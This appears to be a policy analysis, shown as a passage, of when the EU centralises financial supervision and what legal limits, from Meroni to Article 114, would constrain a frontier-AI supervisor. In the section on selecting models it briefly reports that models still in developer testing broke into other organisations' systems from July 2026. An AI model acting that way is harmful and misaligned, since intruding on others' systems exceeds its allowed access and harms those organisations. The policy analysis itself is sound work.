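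Legislators widened the European Banking Authority's role in coordinating anti-money-laundering supervision from 2020. It was the obvious candidate to take on direct supervision too, but its board had just refused to censure two of its own members over Danske. In July 2021 the Commission proposed a new body, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). Governments argued more about which firms it would cover and where it would be based than about whether to create it. Nine cities applied to host it, and Frankfurt won in February 2024. The law took effect that June. AMLA's direct supervision starts in 2028, more than nine years after Danske's admission.

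Money laundering harms people in many countries, but the victims are hard to identify, and finance ministers do not expect to have to pay for the harm. The designers of the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) worked under the threat of a sudden sell-off of Spanish bonds. There was no comparable pressure to set up the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) quickly, and it needed offices, a budget and staff before it could start work.

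### A transfer without a crash

The Commission justified its December 2025 market integration and supervision package by pointing to the fragmentation of EU markets. Apart from the dispute over Malta's crypto licences, no recent failure prompted it. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the market integration package*, US trades settle through two central securities depositories (firms that hold and transfer shares and bonds), and the five largest US trading venues handle 74% of trading, while the ten largest EU venues handle a similar share. Agence Europe's *European Commission presents a wide-ranging legislative package* reported that Maria Albuquerque, the responsible commissioner, blamed national authorities for imposing extra restrictions on firms that try to sell across borders.

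The figures show that Europe's markets are fragmented, but not that supervisors caused this. National tax, insolvency and company law also keep markets apart, and ESMA would not change those laws. Gilles Roth, Luxembourg's finance minister, made a similar point a week later when he predicted that centralisation would add cost and complexity without unlocking any capital. His Italian colleague, Giancarlo Giorgetti, thought direct supervision was premature because ESMA lacked the capacity, and Sweden's minister asked who would do what in a crisis (Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from EU countries to plan for enhanced market supervision*).

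By May 2026 governments had split into three camps over ESMA's remit, according to Agence Europe's *‘MISP’ package*. France, Spain, the Netherlands and Greece wanted the broad remit that the Commission proposed. A large group wanted a narrow one, and Slovakia, Austria, Estonia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Czech Republic objected specifically to ESMA supervising all crypto firms. Portugal, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Finland took a middle position and asked for clear criteria of significance. Most of the narrow camp also wanted national supervisors to keep control of ESMA's decisions.

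Self-interest explains some of these positions. ESMA is based in Paris. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, and its investment funds provide around 15,000 jobs and well over €1 billion a year in tax, according to Tageblatt's *Wir wurden gehört* (2026). Greece and Slovakia are harder to explain this way, since neither has a large financial centre to protect and they took opposite sides.

EU leaders asked for agreement by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package*, 2026). In July, Ireland took over the task of reaching it, though the country has traditionally disliked giving up power over financial services (The Irish Times, *Simon Harris channels Father Ted in search for elusive EU deal*, 2026). Simon Harris, the Irish finance minister, got a deal on 9 October. Only Belgium announced that it would abstain (Tageblatt,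 *Kapitalmarktunion*, 2026).

Besides the concession on crypto firms, the reluctant states got a text under which ESMA would take over supervision of only the most significant cross-border trading venues and major clearing and settlement firms. Luxembourg's fund industry was relieved that its supervision would not move to Paris. Austria's finance ministry accepted the text even though negotiators had not met all its concerns, and stressed that the Austrian authority would keep supervising every firm outside ESMA's direct remit (APA-OTS's *Marterbauer* (2026)). The camp that wanted a stronger ESMA won on governance. A full-time chair and five independent members would make decisions about the firms that ESMA supervises directly, while the national supervisors would keep the main say over rules, strategy and budget, The Brussels Times reported.

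Some of the firms concerned wanted the reform to go further. A group led by Euronext criticised the compromise in November and asked for a transition of no more than a year (Srinivasan, 2026, *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*). Euronext runs stock exchanges in several European countries and deals with several supervisors, so centralisation would remove a cost.

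The European Parliament's economic committee went further than the ministers on 7 December. It voted 38 to 8 for ESMA to supervise all central securities depositories, all central counterparties (the firms that stand between buyer and seller in case one of them defaults), and significant trading venues and crypto firms (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026)). According to PwC Legal, the committee's text would end national authorities' role in market surveillance after three years. PwC Legal also noted that the Czech and Italian lower houses consider the plan a breach of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do so well enough. Parliament and Council still have to reconcile their versions, nearly 18 years after de Larosière's group suggested EU supervision of clearing and settlement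 in 2009.

### Wirecard and the insurers

Wirecard's collapse in 2020 destroyed the savings of shareholders in several countries, and the president of BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, lost his job over it. The German parliament responded with a national law that gave BaFin sole responsibility for checking listed companies' accounts and ended the role of the private panel that had shared the task. ESMA received no comparable power. Wirecard's shareholders and lenders bore the loss, no government had to pay for a rescue, and Germany could repair the fault alone. A central accounts supervisor would also have had to watch thousands of listed companies.

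Some insurance failures look more like Danske. Setanta, a motor insurer with a Maltese licence, sold its policies almost entirely in Ireland and collapsed in 2014, leaving about 75,000 Irish drivers without cover. Danish insurers that sold heavily abroad failed in 2018. These were clear failures of home-country control. The EU responded with more information-sharing, "cooperation platforms" run by EIOPA, and later tighter rules on cross-border business, but EIOPA supervises no insurers directly. Each collapse hurt customers in one or a few countries, and national compensation schemes paid. Insurers also fail slowly, because claims arrive over years and customers cannot withdraw their money overnight as depositors can.

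### Which conditions mattered

Five factors could explain when governments transfer supervision: a visible loss across borders, a public bill that governments share, a few large cross-border firms, an institution ready to take on the task, and compensation for reluctant states.

| Case | Visible cross-border loss | Shared public bill | Few large cross-border firms | Institution ready | Compensation | Result |
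|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESAs | Yes | No | No | Partly | National control of boards | Coordination, 2011 |
| Rating agencies | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Little needed | Direct supervision, 2011 |
| Euro-area banks | Yes | Promised | Yes, among thousands | Yes | Small banks stay national | Direct supervision, 2014 |
| Money laundering | Yes | No | Partly | No | Most firms stay national | Direct supervision from 2028 |
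| Market infrastructure | No | No | Yes | Partly | Narrower scope | Under negotiation |
| Wirecard | Partly | No | No | No | None | National reform |
| Insurance | Small | No | Partly | No | None | Coordination |

A visible loss is not enough to move supervision to EU level, since the insurers had one and their supervision did not move. If the market package becomes law, it will be an example of a transfer without such a loss. Nearly every transfer includes compensation, but so does any deal among 27 governments, so this explains little about why transfers happen. The speed of a transfer depends most on whether an institution is ready. The ECB already existed, had money and prestige, and began work within 28 months, while AMLA will need nine years.

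Whether direct supervision is possible seems to depend most on the number of firms. Each body that supervises firms directly has a short list of them. Where there were many firms, legislators chose the largest or riskiest for direct supervision and left the rest to national authorities.

Only one case in the table, bank supervision, involved a shared bill, and it moved the most power. The shared bill helped to overcome opposition from a government as influential as Germany's on a subject as sensitive as its local banks. Supervision of rating agencies moved to ESMA without a shared bill, but national authorities had little to give up, and ESMA received much weaker powers than the ECB. The law forbids ESMA to interfere with the content of a rating, whereas the ECB can tell a bank to hold billions more in capital. Governments seem willing to centralise supervision when nobody loses much, but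 they seem to transfer more power when they expect to pay for one another's mistakes.

This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on seven cases. The cases are not independent, since the same governments decided all of them and learned from each, and the five conditions were identified after the outcomes were known.

### Failing forward

In *Failing Forward* (2016), the political scientists Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier offer a theory of the whole sequence. They argue that governments with different preferences settle for the least that all of them can accept, and so create incomplete institutions. The gaps later cause a crisis, governments again agree on the minimum further step, and the cycle restarts. The theory combines two older views that scholars usually treat as rivals, one that governments control European integration through hard bargaining and the other that each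 step creates pressure for the next.

Banking fits the theory well. The 2009 compromise left banks under national supervision and national budgets, which was one reason Spain's banks could threaten the euro three years later. The 2012 compromise left out money laundering, and the ABLV case exposed that gap in 2018. Banking union also remains unfinished where the theory would expect, since governments disagree most about deposit insurance.

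The theory fits other cases less well. The failures of Setanta and Wirecard led to little further integration, and the market package is advancing without a failure behind it. If a defender replies that insurance has not yet had a big enough crisis, it becomes hard to name an event that would count against the theory. *The Resilience of Complex Political Systems*, a conference paper on this literature, calls for less speculation and for comparison with other federal-type systems, where powers flow towards the centre and back again. This is useful because a theory built on the euro crisis will tend to emphasise the flow towards the centre.

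In *Failing forward*, Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2021) tested their theory on the refugee crisis, Brexit and the erosion of the rule of law in some member states, as well as on the euro crisis. The paper's most useful lesson for supervision is that whatever governments leave out of a deal tends to be the part they could not agree on, so it will probably be hard to add later without new pressure.

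### General-purpose models go to the Commission

The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 proposed supervising AI through the usual network of national authorities, coordinated by a European board. The draft regulated AI by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which were then little known outside research labs.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later the member states adopted their common position, which dealt with general-purpose AI only in outline. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties for the developers of what it called foundation models. It also called for an AI Office, an independent EU body with its own legal personality that would mainly coordinate national authorities.

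The strongest resistance came late and from large states. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for these models. French and German ministers hoped that two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, would compete with the Americans. The three governments objected mainly to the rules, and much less to who would enforce them. On 8 December, after three days of talks, negotiators agreed to keep binding duties, with the heaviest reserved for the most capable models. They gave enforcement of these duties to the Commission alone, through an office inside it instead of the independent body the Parliament had wanted.

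Legislators justified the Commission's role in the AI Act's preamble by the need to make the best use of expertise concentrated at EU level. They also had a precedent in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which put the Commission in charge of the largest online platforms, partly because many governments had watched Ireland become a bottleneck in data protection. Few companies trained general-purpose AI models, and no national authority had ever supervised them. As with rating agencies in 2011, supervision moved to EU level because no country had much to lose from the move. The decision followed the release of ChatGPT, which soon had 100 million users, rather than a disaster.

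### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the AI Office's supervision beyond models to some AI systems. The proposal was part of a bill that the Commission presented as simplification. The bill's main purpose was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, because technical standards were late and many member states had not named their authorities. The Commission published no impact assessment and called the amendments technical, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

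Judging by the Commission's own figures, simplification is a weak justification for the part of the bill that centralises enforcement. The Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year. Niestadt lists €222.75 million from relaxing a duty to train staff, up to €204 million from the delay and €2.5 million from easier terms for mid-sized companies. These add up to €429.25 million, which leaves almost nothing for centralised enforcement, although a company presumably does save something by answering to one authority instead of 27.

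Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*, reported widespread resistance among members of the European Parliament in February 2026 to what opponents called a "power grab", and amendments that would limit or cancel it. One of the member states' drafts would have required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach, and the next only allowed it to, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The later draft also gave the Office's inspectors access to premises, documents and staff, on the model of competition law. It wrote the Office's powers into the Act, whereas the Commission had wanted to specify them later by itself (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

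The exceptions for police, border authorities and financial institutions came from the member states' position of 13 March. National authorities are strongest in these fields, and the exception for financial institutions kept banks' AI systems with the supervisors who already knew the banks. Five days later, Parliament's committees voted 101 to 9 for their own version. The law passed in July, eight months after the proposal.

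Governments took longer than that to agree a negotiating position on ESMA, although both packages were justified by competitiveness. The Omnibus had a deadline, because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026 without standards or, in many countries, supervisors. Ministers who wanted to delay those rules therefore had a reason to accept the rest of the package. ESMA would also take work from market supervisors with long-established staff and industry support, whereas many of the AI authorities that lost powers to the AI Office barely existed. The Omnibus resembles failing forward in that the network of national authorities was not ready on time, and part of its task moved to EU level before it had supervised anyone.

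### What frontier AI lacks

Frontier AI easily meets two of the five conditions. A few companies train the most capable models and sell them throughout the EU, and the Commission could take on the task, though it had to hire most of the experts it needed. Little compensation has been needed, since only a handful of member states have a developer to protect. The condition of a visible cross-border loss has not been met so far. The safety incidents about which the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 cost far less than a bank rescue.

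Governments also have no shared bill for harm caused by AI, and this probably matters more for what the AI Office becomes than for where it sits. In 2012 the governments that expected to pay for bank failures demanded control before they would lend, in the form of a supervisor that examined banks continuously and could act before they failed. No government expects to pay for a German company's losses from a cyberattack carried out with the help of an American model. The victim bears the loss or sues under national law, and in 2025 the Commission dropped its proposal for common EU rules on AI liability. Finance ministers therefore have no particular reason to ask whether the AI Office reads test results before or after a model's release.

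Governments could agree in advance to share the cost of an AI catastrophe, for instance through a common fund that pays for losses beyond what developers can insure. Nuclear power gives a reason for caution about whether this would lead to central supervision. Under a 1963 treaty, several European states have agreed to contribute jointly to compensation after a reactor accident, but national regulators still oversee reactor safety. The common tier is €300 million, though, which is small compared with the €100 billion that Spain requested for its banks.

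If an AI system shut down hospitals in five countries, each government would probably compensate its own citizens first, as the British and Dutch governments did when Landsbanki failed, so the disaster would not necessarily create a shared bill. After 2008, losses of that kind led to the European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate national supervisors. Governments agreed to a supervisor with the ECB's powers only once they faced having to pay for banks in other countries.

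## What the EU treaties allow

When euro-area leaders agreed on a single bank supervisor in June 2012, the treaties already contained a clause for one. Governments had written it into the Maastricht Treaty two decades earlier but had never used it. The treaties have no such clause for AI, so the powers of a frontier AI supervisor have to come from articles that governments wrote for other purposes.

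The EU has only the powers that its member states gave it by treaty, a principle called conferral. A national parliament can pass a law on any subject unless the constitution forbids it, whereas EU legislators must point to a treaty article that covers their action. That article, the legal basis, also determines how many governments have to agree. A government that opposes a law can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, to annul it for lack of a proper basis. Companies can raise the same objection when they appeal against a fine, which is how an AI developer would most likely bring the question to court.

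### The possible legal bases

Banking supervision rests on Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It allows the Council, where national ministers sit, to give the ECB "specific tasks" in the prudential supervision of banks and other financial institutions, except insurers. Prudential supervision means checking that a firm is financially sound. All member states have to agree, including those outside the euro, which gave Britain the leverage to obtain its special voting rule in the European Banking Authority.

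Article 127(6) TFEU, the legal basis for the ECB's supervision of banks, cannot be used to set up a central supervisor for frontier AI. It allows the Council to give tasks only to the ECB, and only over financial institutions. OpenAI and Mistral take no deposits and make no loans, so they fall outside it. The ECB can ask a bank how it controls the risks of an AI model it has bought, but this affects the developer only indirectly, through the banks that use its models.

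Article 114 TFEU is the legal basis for the European Supervisory Authorities and nearly all of the AI Act. It allows EU legislators to harmonise national laws to improve the working of the internal market. The Commission proposes these laws, and the Parliament and the Council decide on them together. In the Council, 15 of the 27 governments can approve a law if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The AI Act also relies on Article 16, on data protection, for its limits on police use of facial recognition and similar systems.

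Article 114 does not mention supervisors, so how far it extends to them depends on the CJEU. In 2000 the Court annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising. CVCE's *The legality of acts* summarises the judgment as holding that the article's forerunner gave legislators no general power to regulate the internal market. A law has to remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. If it does, legislators may also pursue health or safety, even as their main aim. AI rules meet this condition fairly easily. If France and Poland each required their own tests before release, a developer would face two sets of rules for one model. A law that aimed only to prevent a catastrophe, and harmonised nothing, would be much harder to defend.

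Article 352 TFEU lets legislators act when the EU needs to do so to reach a treaty objective and no other article gives them the power. Every government must agree and the European Parliament must consent. The German government may vote in favour only after the German parliament has passed a law approving the step. Legislators cannot use Article 352 to pursue the aims of the EU's foreign and security policy, and the CJEU held in 1996 that they may not use it for what would really be a treaty amendment.

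### How much an agency may decide

The main limit on EU agencies comes from a 1958 judgment about scrap iron. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, was short of scrap, and its executive, the High Authority, wanted to keep the domestic price from rising to the price of imports. All steel companies had to share the extra cost of imports, and private-law agencies in Brussels set each company's contribution rate (Patrin, 2021, *Meroni Behind the Scenes*). The Court annulled the payment demands after two Italian companies contested them.

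In a passage that Patrin (2021) reproduces, the Court said that an authority may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use judges can check against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that the recipient is in effect making economic policy. Delegating such wide discretion brings about "an actual transfer of responsibility". The High Authority had kept a right to refuse the agencies' decisions, but the Court found this insufficient. Governments had divided power among particular institutions and placed particular checks on each, and those checks would have little effect if an institution could pass its power to someone else.

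Under the Meroni doctrine, an agency can apply a standard that someone else has chosen, such as checking whether a boiler wall is 10 millimetres thick, but it cannot decide how much risk of explosion a town should accept.

The doctrine did not settle whether legislators could create an agency under Article 114 at all. In 2004 they set up the European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA) to advise on computer security, and the British government sued. It approved of the agency's work but argued that Article 114's forerunner was for harmonising national laws, and that an agency achieves something that identical laws in every member state could not. Britain preferred the forerunner of Article 352, which, as Out-Law noted, required a unanimous vote in the Council.

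The Court rejected this in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2006). It held that legislators may choose the method of harmonisation, particularly in technically complex fields, and may create a body to help apply harmonised rules if its tasks are closely linked to those rules. The Court also considered how fast the technology was developing, and that the agency was set up for a limited period and would be evaluated before any extension. This reasoning would suit an AI agency well. But ENISA only gave non-binding advice, so the case left open whether an agency could bind companies.

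Britain challenged a 2012 regulation that allowed ESMA to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency, with binding effect on markets throughout the EU. Short sellers sell shares that they do not own, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Jääskinen (2013), thought that ESMA's power went beyond harmonisation and that the Court should annul it. The Court disagreed and upheld the power in January 2014.

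The Court's press release, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014), lists the detailed conditions on which the Court relied. ESMA could act only against a threat with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consider effects on market efficiency, consult other bodies, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could specify the criteria further. The Court found these powers "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review, in a field that requires specialist expertise. It also held that measures under Article 114 can include decisions addressed to individual firms. A 1981 judgment, *Romano*, had barred an administrative body from adopting acts with the force of law. The Court found that this did not prevent ESMA from having its powers, because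 the treaties now expressly allow EU agencies to adopt acts of general application.

Ten years later the Court ruled on a decision that an EU agency could not make alone. On 7 June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with large failing banks, adopted a scheme to sell Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, to Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the scheme the same morning. Two foundations sued the SRB. The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted that they could, and the Commission appealed.

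The CJEU ruled in June 2024, in *Commission v SRB*, that the foundations had sued the wrong body. According to the court's summary, resolving a bank means weighing financial stability, national budgets and the interests of shareholders and creditors, and the Commission or the Council must make the final judgment. The SRB's scheme therefore bound nobody until the Commission endorsed it. The Commission has 24 hours to object to the discretionary parts, and if it objects, the SRB must amend the scheme within eight hours. Under the scrap scheme, by contrast, the High Authority could refuse a decision but could not rewrite it.

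The Commission might not use its power to rewrite the SRB's resolution scheme when a bank has to be sold before the markets open. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, reports Filipe Brito Bastos's objection to the General Court's handling of the case, which is that if the Commission may just refer to the SRB's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it made a choice or only validated one. The CJEU's answer was mostly formal, that whoever signs the decision is answerable for it in court.

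In December 2025 the Court ruled against ABLV, the Latvian bank that collapsed after the US money-laundering accusation. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) had decided in 2018 not to rescue or restructure the bank, and ABLV argued that an agency could not take that decision alone. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), the bank lost because, to decide against resolution, the SRB only has to find that the legal conditions are not met. It does not choose tools, commit money or impose measures. The judges added that their 2024 findings applied only to resolution schemes. The SRB welcomed the confirmation that it can take such decisions without other institutions' endorsement.

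Commentators disagree about how much of Meroni remains. Simoncini describes a doctrine that practice and case law have gradually eroded. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, treats it as superseded, citing the short-selling judgment and the creation of AMLA. The Florence School of Banking and Finance sees signs of a revival in the 2024 ruling. "Superseded" is too strong, because the Court used Meroni in 2024 to hold that an agency's most important decision had no legal effect of its own, and AMLA has yet to supervise a firm directly. The judgments are easier to reconcile if the test is what kind of choice an agency makes and how much of that choice others have already made.

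Put together, they give a checklist for any power that legislators might want to give an agency.

| Question | Case | Answer for an agency supervising frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task help to apply harmonised EU rules? | ENISA | Yes, if it applies the AI Act |
| Did legislators or the Commission set the criteria in advance? | Meroni, short selling | Yes for deadlines and documents, mostly not for acceptable risk |
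| Does the decision call for expertise, without a choice between public goals? | Short selling, Commission v SRB | Yes for running a test, no for weighing a model's benefits against its dangers |
| If it involves such a choice, can the Commission or the Council change the content? | Meroni, Commission v SRB | Depends on how legislators write the law |
| Can judges review the decision, and does the firm know whom to sue? | Meroni, short selling, Commission v SRB | Yes, if the law is clear about who decides |

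ESMA's fines on credit rating agencies show how legislators can pass this test. The law lists the possible breaches, sets a range of fines for each and prescribes how much to add or subtract for aggravating and mitigating factors. ESMA has to establish the facts, and much of its remaining work is calculating the fine under these rules.

### Who holds the power in banking

EU legislators give agencies their powers. The ECB received tasks that national supervisors had performed, and in 2019 two courts disagreed about what the member states had kept.

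Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank), the development bank of a German state, was large enough for direct ECB supervision but asked for an exception because it considered itself safe enough to leave to German supervisors. The General Court dismissed its case in 2017, and the CJEU confirmed the result in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019). The judges held that the ECB has exclusive competence for the tasks in the SSM regulation, for small banks as well as large ones. National authorities that supervise small banks are carrying out an ECB competence in decentralised form (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017). Showing that German supervision was good enough therefore did not entitle L-Bank to an exception. The German think tank cep, in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, criticised the ruling and argued that the competence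 is shared.

Twelve weeks after the CJEU's L-Bank judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints that the banking union went beyond the treaties, provided its rules are read strictly. According to the court's press release, *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019), the judges held that national authorities supervise smaller banks under their own original powers, not powers delegated back by the ECB. Article 127(6) covers only specific tasks, so transferring all banking supervision to the ECB would plainly exceed it. The judges thought L-Bank was compatible with this because the CJEU had not given the ECB comprehensive supervision of smaller banks. That is a generous reading, since the CJEU had called the ECB's competence exclusive. In BaFin's *Banking union legally valid* (2019), its president, Felix Hufeld, welcomed the recognition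 of national authorities' primary powers.

The dispute has little effect on day-to-day supervision. National authorities supervise the smaller banks under the ECB's general instructions and keep the tasks that the SSM regulation leaves out, such as consumer protection. The dispute would matter if the ECB began taking over the supervision of many small banks. The CJEU would see the ECB using a competence it already has, whereas the German court might see it taking one that belongs to the member states. The CJEU has the last word on EU law, but the German court claims a right to disregard EU acts that clearly exceed the treaties. It first used that right in May 2020, against an ECB bond-buying programme that the CJEU had upheld.

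In its 2019 judgment, the German court also doubted whether Article 114 could support the creation of the SRB, but accepted it on condition that the SRB keeps strictly within its tasks. It held that independent agencies weaken democratic control, so they must remain exceptional and need compensating safeguards such as reporting duties and judicial review. German voters can bring complaints of this kind, and an agency with power over frontier AI would be an obvious target.

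The AI Act avoids the L-Bank problem for models because national authorities never had a role in supervising them. For AI systems, ordinary legislation under Article 114 sets the boundary between the AI Office and national authorities. A majority of governments could move that boundary in the AI Omnibus, whereas changing the ECB's supervisory tasks under Article 127(6) requires every government to agree.

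### Three designs

A frontier AI supervisor could take three forms: the Commission acting through the AI Office, as it does now; an agency set up under Article 114 that takes binding decisions on models; or an independent body with discretion like the ECB's. The table gives the likely legal position for each power.

| Power | Commission through the AI Office | Agency under Article 114 | Independent body with ECB-like discretion |
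|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, inspect, test models | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Fine a developer for a breach | Possible | Possible with set criteria | Possible with set criteria |
| License models before release | Probably possible, with a new law | Contestable unless the conditions are measurable | Treaty change if the body sets its own conditions |
| Stop a training run | Contestable | More contestable | Treaty change for a free choice of when to act |
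| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Possible within the law's limits | Only if the Commission or Council can change the decision | Treaty change |

The existing treaties are enough for the Commission's present role. Meroni is no obstacle, because the Commission is a treaty institution and the AI Office is one of its departments. Legislators have to settle the essential choices in the law, but they can leave the Commission wide discretion over the rest, even under scientific uncertainty. In a recent case in the Court's digest, the Commission had refused to approve the chemical cyanamide for use in biocides, and the producer complained that no official guidance existed on how to assess the risk of hormone disruption. The judges held that the Commission could act on the precautionary principle before anyone had fully demonstrated how serious the risk was. The Commission could use the same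 argument to defend refusing to let a model onto the market if evaluations suggested, but did not prove, that the model could help someone make a weapon.

The AI Act does not require a licence for models, but legislators could probably add that requirement. In 2005 the CJEU upheld a central EU authorisation scheme for smoke flavourings in food, adopted under the forerunner of Article 114. An agency assesses each flavouring and the Commission decides whether to authorise it. A developer challenging a licensing requirement would have a better chance arguing that it was disproportionate than that the EU lacked the power to impose it.

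Halting a training run is harder to justify, because a model that a company trains and never sells has a weak link to the internal market. Defenders of the power could cite the EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments, which rests on Article 114. It requires scientists to obtain authorisation before they begin, even for basic research, partly because different national rules would distort trade in the resulting products. Similar reasoning could cover dangerous training runs, at least where the developer means to sell the model. A model used only inside the company would test the limits of Article 114. A sound legal basis would not help the EU stop a run in Texas, although the EU could keep the resulting model off its own market.

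Whether an agency could take over the AI Office's powers depends largely on which of them involve policy choices. Bruegel classes investigations, information requests, audits and tests as technical. It classes designating models and judging whether a developer has done enough about systemic risk as discretionary, and says fines could count as technical if the criteria are tight. Bruegel considers the AI Act less exposed to a Meroni challenge than the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms, because the AI Act works mostly like product regulation. That argument is persuasive for paperwork and for the threshold of 10^25 training operations, which an agency can check by counting. It is less persuasive for the duties on the most capable models, because someone has to judge whether a developer has made a cyberattack unlikely enough, and the law sets no numerical threshold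 for that.

Legislators could deal with this in two ways. They could replace judgment with measurable standards, as in aviation, where the EU Aviation Safety Agency, created under the treaty's transport provisions, certifies aircraft designs itself by applying detailed technical requirements. Experts have not agreed on comparable standards for a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, but if evaluation methods improve, an agency could lawfully decide more. Legislators could instead copy the SRB arrangement, in which an agency proposes decisions and the Commission can rewrite them before a deadline. This is legally safer, but it restores the Commission's influence, which an agency might be meant to remove.

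The ABLV judgment only partly supports giving an agency the power to license AI models. Like the SRB's decision in that case, a refusal to license a model could be a finding that legal conditions are not met. But the SRB's decision imposed nothing on ABLV, whereas a refusal would keep a product off a market of 450 million people. ESMA's power to withdraw a rating agency's registration is a closer precedent, though the law bars ESMA from judging the content of ratings. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess in 2029 whether the EU needs an agency, which would be a natural time to settle what powers the treaties allow it.

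The existing treaties could not support a new body with the ECB's discretion. The ECB can require a bank to hold more capital based on its own assessment of the bank's risks, and no other institution can rewrite that decision. It has this freedom because it is a treaty institution and a treaty clause provides for its powers. Article 114 cannot give a new body the same freedom to decide how much danger from an AI model Europe should tolerate. Article 352 probably cannot either, because Meroni protects the balance between institutions whichever article legislators choose. Article 352 requires unanimity, so governments would be unlikely to sue, but a company still could.

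Governments could instead add an AI clause to the treaties, modelled on Article 127(6), that would let the Council give specific tasks to a named body. All 27 member states would have to ratify it, and Ireland would most likely hold a referendum first. Governments could not use the simplified procedure for amending the treaties, because it cannot extend the EU's powers. Few governments would start a treaty revision for this alone. But if they were revising the treaties for another reason, adding the clause would take little extra work. They could do so before it is needed, as they did with the clause for banks, which went unused for 20 years.

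Governments can also sign a separate treaty outside EU law, as they did in 2014 to pool the bank levies they collected for the euro area's fund for failing banks. Article 114 excludes tax measures, so a common fund for AI disasters might need a similar treaty. Such a treaty could not take away powers that the AI Act gives the Commission.

### National security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act therefore excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This limit would apply to all three designs, including an ECB-like body, unless governments removed it by changing the treaty.

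A government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the CJEU held that EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to pass data to its intelligence services, because the duty falls on private firms. By the same logic, a commercial model stays under the AI Act even if intelligence services want to use it to find software flaws. A model that a defence ministry trains for its own use falls outside the Act. Cases in between will be difficult, such as when a developer sells the public one version of a model and gives a ministry another with the safeguards removed. The AI Office could examine the public version but might never learn what the ministry's version can do.

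Access to information is likely to become a problem sooner. Under Article 346 TFEU, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. To find out whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, a supervisor needs knowledge held by defence laboratories and intelligence services, which it can only request. Bank supervisors rarely have this problem, since most of what they need is in the bank's own books.

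## Which firms and models fall under the central supervisor

Wherever EU legislators created a central supervisor, they gave it only a few firms to supervise directly, so they had to decide which ones. For banks, they based the test mainly on size. For frontier AI, they based it on the amount of computation used in training and applied it to each model, not to the company behind it. Both the computation test and its application to individual models have come under strain since July 2026, when models that their developers were still testing broke into other organisations' systems.

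### How a bank comes under the ECB

The regulation that created the Single Supervisory Mechanism gives five ways for a bank to count as "significant", and one is enough.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Size | Total assets above €30 billion |
| National importance | Assets above 20% of the home country's annual output, unless they are below €5 billion |
| Largest in the country | One of the three most significant banks in its member state |
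| Cross-border activity | Assets above €5 billion, subsidiary banks in at least two other participating countries, and more than 20% of assets or liabilities across borders |
| Public rescue | The bank has requested or received money directly from the euro area's rescue fund |

Most banks on the list qualify by size. The ECB has supervised about 110 to 130 banks at a time since 2014. The number is now near the bottom of that range, and those banks hold about 85% of banking assets. The rescue criterion has mattered little because no bank has taken capital directly from the fund.

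The ECB directly supervised ABLV, the Latvian bank that collapsed in 2018, only because it was one of the three most significant banks in Latvia. ABLV had less than €4 billion in assets, well below the €30 billion threshold. Its assets equalled about 14% of Latvia's annual output, which was also too little to qualify. A bank with under €5 billion could not qualify through national importance or cross-border activity, and ABLV had not asked the rescue fund for money. German authorities, by contrast, continued to supervise savings banks several times its size.

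That makes more sense as a way to ensure the ECB has first-hand knowledge of every participating country's banking system than as a way to cover the banks that could do most damage to the euro area. Some participating countries are too small to have a bank with €30 billion in assets.

The ECB reviews the list every year. A bank that crosses a threshold joins it, but a bank that shrinks leaves only after meeting none of the criteria for three years in a row. This keeps a bank with assets of around €30 billion from repeatedly changing supervisors. The ECB can also make an exception in "particular circumstances", which L-Bank requested without success.

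The ECB may take over supervision of a smaller bank at any time if it thinks this necessary to keep supervision consistently strict. It must consult the national authority but does not need its agreement, and it has rarely used the power. In 2019 it took over supervision of PNB Banka, a small Latvian bank, at the Latvian authority's request, and declared the bank failing within six months. The power may be more useful as a threat, since national supervisors have a reason to be strict with a bank they could lose to the ECB.

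### Selecting firms by risk

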